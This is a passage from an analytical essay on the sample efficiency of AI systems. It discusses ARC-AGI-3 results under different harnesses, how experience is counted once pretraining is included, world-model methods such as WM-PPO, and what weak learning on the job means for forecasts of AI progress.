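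The release figure depends on the version of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players, while the April revision uses the median player who completed the level, which is easier to match. This may explain part of Opus 4.6's increase, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, so something else must have changed too. Either way, the models had learned almost nothing, since completing only the first level of every five-level game at human efficiency would have earned 6.7%.

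The strongest models tend either to fail a game completely or, once they have worked out its rules, to play it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. Most of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is therefore probably due to models solving more levels, not to a gradual fall in actions per level. A doubling time fitted to these scores would not be comparable with Dorner's.

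### Why the same model also scored 99.9%

A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It passes each screen to the model, carries out the chosen action, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still access. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from one action to the next, and a feature called compaction shortens a long history instead of dropping its oldest parts.

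GPT-6 Astra's best score with the Provider Adapter was 99.9%, on the same 55 games and the same day. Its lowest score with this harness was 96.7%, with no reasoning effort, still far above its best Standard score of 62.7% at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI reports that keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model generated to a sixth.

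Memory therefore has a large effect on how many actions a system needs, much as DQN learned far less without its replay buffer. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because people remember why they made their earlier moves. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses. On the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

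A harness can also contain human knowledge of the game. In early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, does not accept software made for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost.

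Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Counting only actions on the new task, it was therefore about twice as sample-efficient as the median person who completed the level. It also cost much more, at about $340 per game for the 99.9% run, while testers received roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

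### Two ways of counting experience

Atari 100k counts only the steps an agent takes on the new task. A second count would include all the data a learner has ever used, including pretraining. The two counts are almost the same for EfficientZero but very different for people and language models:

| Learner | Samples on the new task | All data ever used |
|---|---|---|
| A person learning an Atari game | About two hours, or 100,000 steps | About 175,000 waking hours by age 30 |
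| EfficientZero learning an Atari game | 100,000 steps | The same 100,000 steps, not counting its developers' test runs |
| GPT-6 Astra learning an ARC-AGI-3 level | About half the median person's actions | Probably trillions of words, plus later training |

EfficientZero is roughly level with the human reference on the median Atari game if we count only experience on the task itself. If we also count earlier learning, it is far more efficient than a person, because it starts from an untrained network. Astra beats the median person on ARC-AGI-3 when only experience on the task counts, but it uses far more data than a person once pretraining is included. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words, and tens of thousands of years to read many trillions.

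Astra therefore doesn't belong on the Atari 100k curve, which tracks how quickly agents learn from scratch. Adding it would make it look as if learning algorithms had improved hugely, when much of the reduction in actions comes from learning done earlier, in pretraining. Testing Astra on Atari would not solve the problem, since its training data probably includes guides to those games.

Pretraining can still be worthwhile, because one model can use it for many tasks. If pretraining uses D pieces of data, each new task takes s more, and the model learns N tasks, the average is

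data per task = s + D / N

Suppose that a language model is pretrained on D = 10 trillion words and then needs s = 1,000 steps per task, while an agent without pretraining needs 100,000 steps per task. If a word of text counted the same as a step, the language model would use less data only after about 100 million tasks. But existing text costs very little to obtain compared with a step on a robot, so a forecast of costs can't treat the two as equal. It also has to account for whether useful pretraining data already exists for the task or someone has to collect it.

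Pretraining also makes it harder to tell whether a task is new. ARC Prize's designers tried to make each game unlike existing ones, and made the private games deliberately different from the public ones. But they believe that developers' training data had already densely covered their two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. In a test on one of those benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched number codes to colours, although the prompt did not explain the codes or name the benchmark.

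Claude Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 raise a similar doubt, because Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games became public and may have trained it on similar puzzles. According to results cited by The Decoder, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of one Witness puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. We would expect this pattern if the model had been trained on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't show what was in Anthropic's training data.

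### World models written as notes and code

Astra's records of play suggest that it needed so few actions because it took notes and used them to plan. It wrote down the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned, using a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize describes these notes as symbolic world models. Like MuZero's networks, they describe the results of actions.

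With a different harness that let it run code, Astra built programs of this kind. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and patrol movements. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The people in the tests had no such tools, so this result isn't a fair comparison of efficiency.

Learning a written rule can take far fewer examples than training a neural network to make the same prediction. If an invented game has a door that opens when the player touches a blue square, a language model might write down the rule after seeing this once and test it with one more action. MuZero would have to adjust thousands of weights over many examples. The language model needs fewer samples only because it already learned concepts such as "door" and "opens when" in pretraining.

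*Schema* (2026) develops the same approach by having agents infer programs that describe an unknown environment. It uses the 25 public games, which contain 183 levels, because the private games aren't available for general academic use. The public games are easier, so results on them can't be compared with Astra's 99.9%.

### Training a language agent with a world model

A learned world model can also help train a language model on a task. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. An agent might have to find a plate, clean it and put it in a cabinet. It receives a reward of 1 if it finishes within 40 actions and 0 otherwise, so the reward after a failure doesn't show which action was the mistake.

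Their method, WM-PPO, adds a world model to PPO, the model-free method. The policy, the world model and the critic, which estimates the probability of success from each situation, are separately adapted versions of one small language model. At each step, training works as follows:

1. The policy proposes four actions, and the agent carries out the first.
2. The world model predicts the text that would follow each different action.
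3. The critic estimates the probability of success after each predicted result.
4. The policy learns to favour the action with the highest estimate, and the critic learns from the average of the four.

If one of the four proposals is the preferred action, it gets a training signal of +3/4 and each of the others gets −1/4, so the agent can learn about actions it never took. In one task from the harder text game ScienceWorld, the agent had to focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. The game allowed it to focus on air, but air can't be moved. The critics' estimates of the chance of success were 0.03 to 0.34 after focusing on air and 0.54 to 0.80 after going to the hallway. When Gao and colleagues played on from both situations 24 times, the agent never succeeded after focusing on air and succeeded 19 times after going to the hallway.

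Many predictions are less reliable than this, so WM-PPO checks them against real play. It returns to earlier points in a game, tries a different action, and sees whether the action with the higher estimate leads to a better outcome. It groups these comparisons by how far apart the two estimates were, and gives each group a weight of

w = [n / (n + 40)] × (g / 0.05), kept between 0 and 1

Here n is the number of recent comparisons in the group, and g is the average gain in real reward from the preferred action. If 60 comparisons show an average gain of 0.04, the weight is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. A group with fewer than 20 comparisons has no influence.

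| Method | ALFWorld: real steps | ALFWorld: success | ScienceWorld: real steps | ScienceWorld: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WM-PPO | 102,000 | 87.5% | 128,000 | 52.9% |
| PPO | 105,000 | 63.5% | 113,000 | 39.3% |
| PPO with more play | 150,000 | 83.1% | 156,000 | 43.8% |

WM-PPO's three runs passed 80% on ALFWorld after 69,000 to 97,000 steps. PPO with more play needed 129,000 to 141,000 steps, so WM-PPO was 1.3 to 2 times as sample-efficient at that level. But WM-PPO used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO with a similar number of steps.

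The saving is smaller if we count the initial training that all the agents shared and the steps WM-PPO repeats to return to an earlier point in a game, which the figures leave out. With the repeated steps included, WM-PPO makes about as many calls to the game as PPO with more play. Repeating steps is easy in a text game that always responds in the same way, but a robot would have to carry out every step again and might not end up in the same situation.

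As with SimPLe, better model-free baselines weaken the case for the world model. Two refinements of PPO passed 80% on ALFWorld after 63,000 and 64,000 steps, at least as early as WM-PPO. The world model's advantage is clearer on ScienceWorld, where the best refinement reached 46.5%. But WM-PPO's lead there shrank from 6.5 points to 2.2 when the agents sampled their actions instead of always taking the most probable one, and the refinement was run only once.

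Gao and colleagues also tested a simpler version of WM-PPO that did not train the critic on the predicted results. It succeeded in 88.4% of ALFWorld games when they kept updating its world model, but only 76.3% when they stopped. Lu and colleagues saw similar declines in several Atari agents, so language pretraining doesn't remove the need to correct a model as the policy changes.

### Reading the rules instead of learning them

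Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, report a much larger gain in sample efficiency. They gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of various simulated environments and had it write a program to control the agent. It could test and revise its programs, and the experimenters counted every step of those tests. The finished program received the same observations as the reinforcement-learning agents.

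| Task | Astra's program | DreamerV3 | Best-known model-free method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door | 1,789 | 400,000 | DQN never reached the target |
| Land a spacecraft without wind | 20,316 | 1,100,000 | PPO: 2,133,333 |
| Walk on two legs | 529,773 | 2,166,667 | PPO: 633,333 |

The table gives the average number of steps needed to reach a set target. On the door task, DreamerV3 needed 224 times as many steps as Astra, but the comparison is unequal because Astra had the source code, which contains the rules that DreamerV3 had to discover. AlphaZero's programmers likewise gave it the rules of chess. In another set of tasks, Astra saw no examples of play and still wrote programs that succeeded every time, which is possible when there is nothing left to find out about the environment.

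The saving was much smaller for walking, where Astra needed 16% fewer steps than PPO. A programmer can know the equations of motion without knowing how to balance a moving body. Astra's programs also did worse than several standard methods at learning precise movements from recordings. Reading the rules may therefore help little with the assembly tasks on which robots most need sample efficiency, and a real workshop has no source code to read in any case.

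### Whether weak learning will slow AI progress

Forecasters who expect slower progress mostly accept that language models are capable, but doubt that they can learn new work as people do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and contrasted them with teenagers, who learn to drive in about ten hours. In another interview that year, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that useful agents were about a decade away, partly because current ones can't keep learning as they work. Patel suspects that recent progress has come mostly from better data.

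*ARC-AGI-3* made the argument more explicitly in March. It states that reasoning models can automate a field if they already have enough knowledge of it and a computer can check their answers exactly. Programming meets both conditions. In other fields, companies have to collect knowledge and build ways of checking answers, which is expensive. If this is right, AI will spread from field to field only as fast as companies make that investment, and a high score in one field is weak evidence of when the next will follow.

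Events since March have weakened part of this case. The foundation expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, but within six months Astra no longer did. A model can evidently learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from very few actions, at least when the game is short and its rules are fixed. Pretraining seems to have given it not only facts but also general methods for exploring and testing ideas.

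But the sceptics' concern about learning at work remains. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person minutes, always responds the same way, and has a definite end. Astra keeps what it learns about the game in notes and a summary of the conversation, and its network doesn't change. An employee who spends a year learning how a company works has to retain far more. The results on Witness also suggest that some of the recent gains may be confined to familiar kinds of puzzle. ARC Prize says that its games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

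The simplest counterargument is that these weaknesses keep shrinking as models improve, even if nobody can explain exactly why. In July, when the record on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, Alberto observed that models would reach the benchmark's limit by the end of the year if the trend continued. They reached it by September with the Provider Adapter, though not with the Standard harness. Alberto's extrapolation used only a handful of scores and no theory of how models learn. However, models had also solved earlier benchmarks in the series soon after they began to improve on them, so this was a safer prediction than extending the trend to jobs that take months.

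Another argument is that developers can get around the problem by generating more data. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a model could invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning until it had covered millions of cases, which the foundation regards as a way of overfitting its benchmark. For a forecast of economic effects, it hardly matters whether an AI learned a job efficiently or practised millions of versions of it, as long as such practice is possible. It is possible for programming and many puzzles, but much harder for running a company, because realistic cases are hard to generate.

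AI systems might also take over the research needed to close the gap, by designing better learning algorithms or building the simulators and tests that new fields lack. Alberto reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, on its own, carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. This is some evidence that AI can do part of a developer's work, but OpenAI is describing its own model, and running a known training process is easier than inventing a more efficient one. If sample efficiency is holding AI back, AI systems are better placed to work on it than on most other long tasks, because a computer can run the experiments and measure the results.
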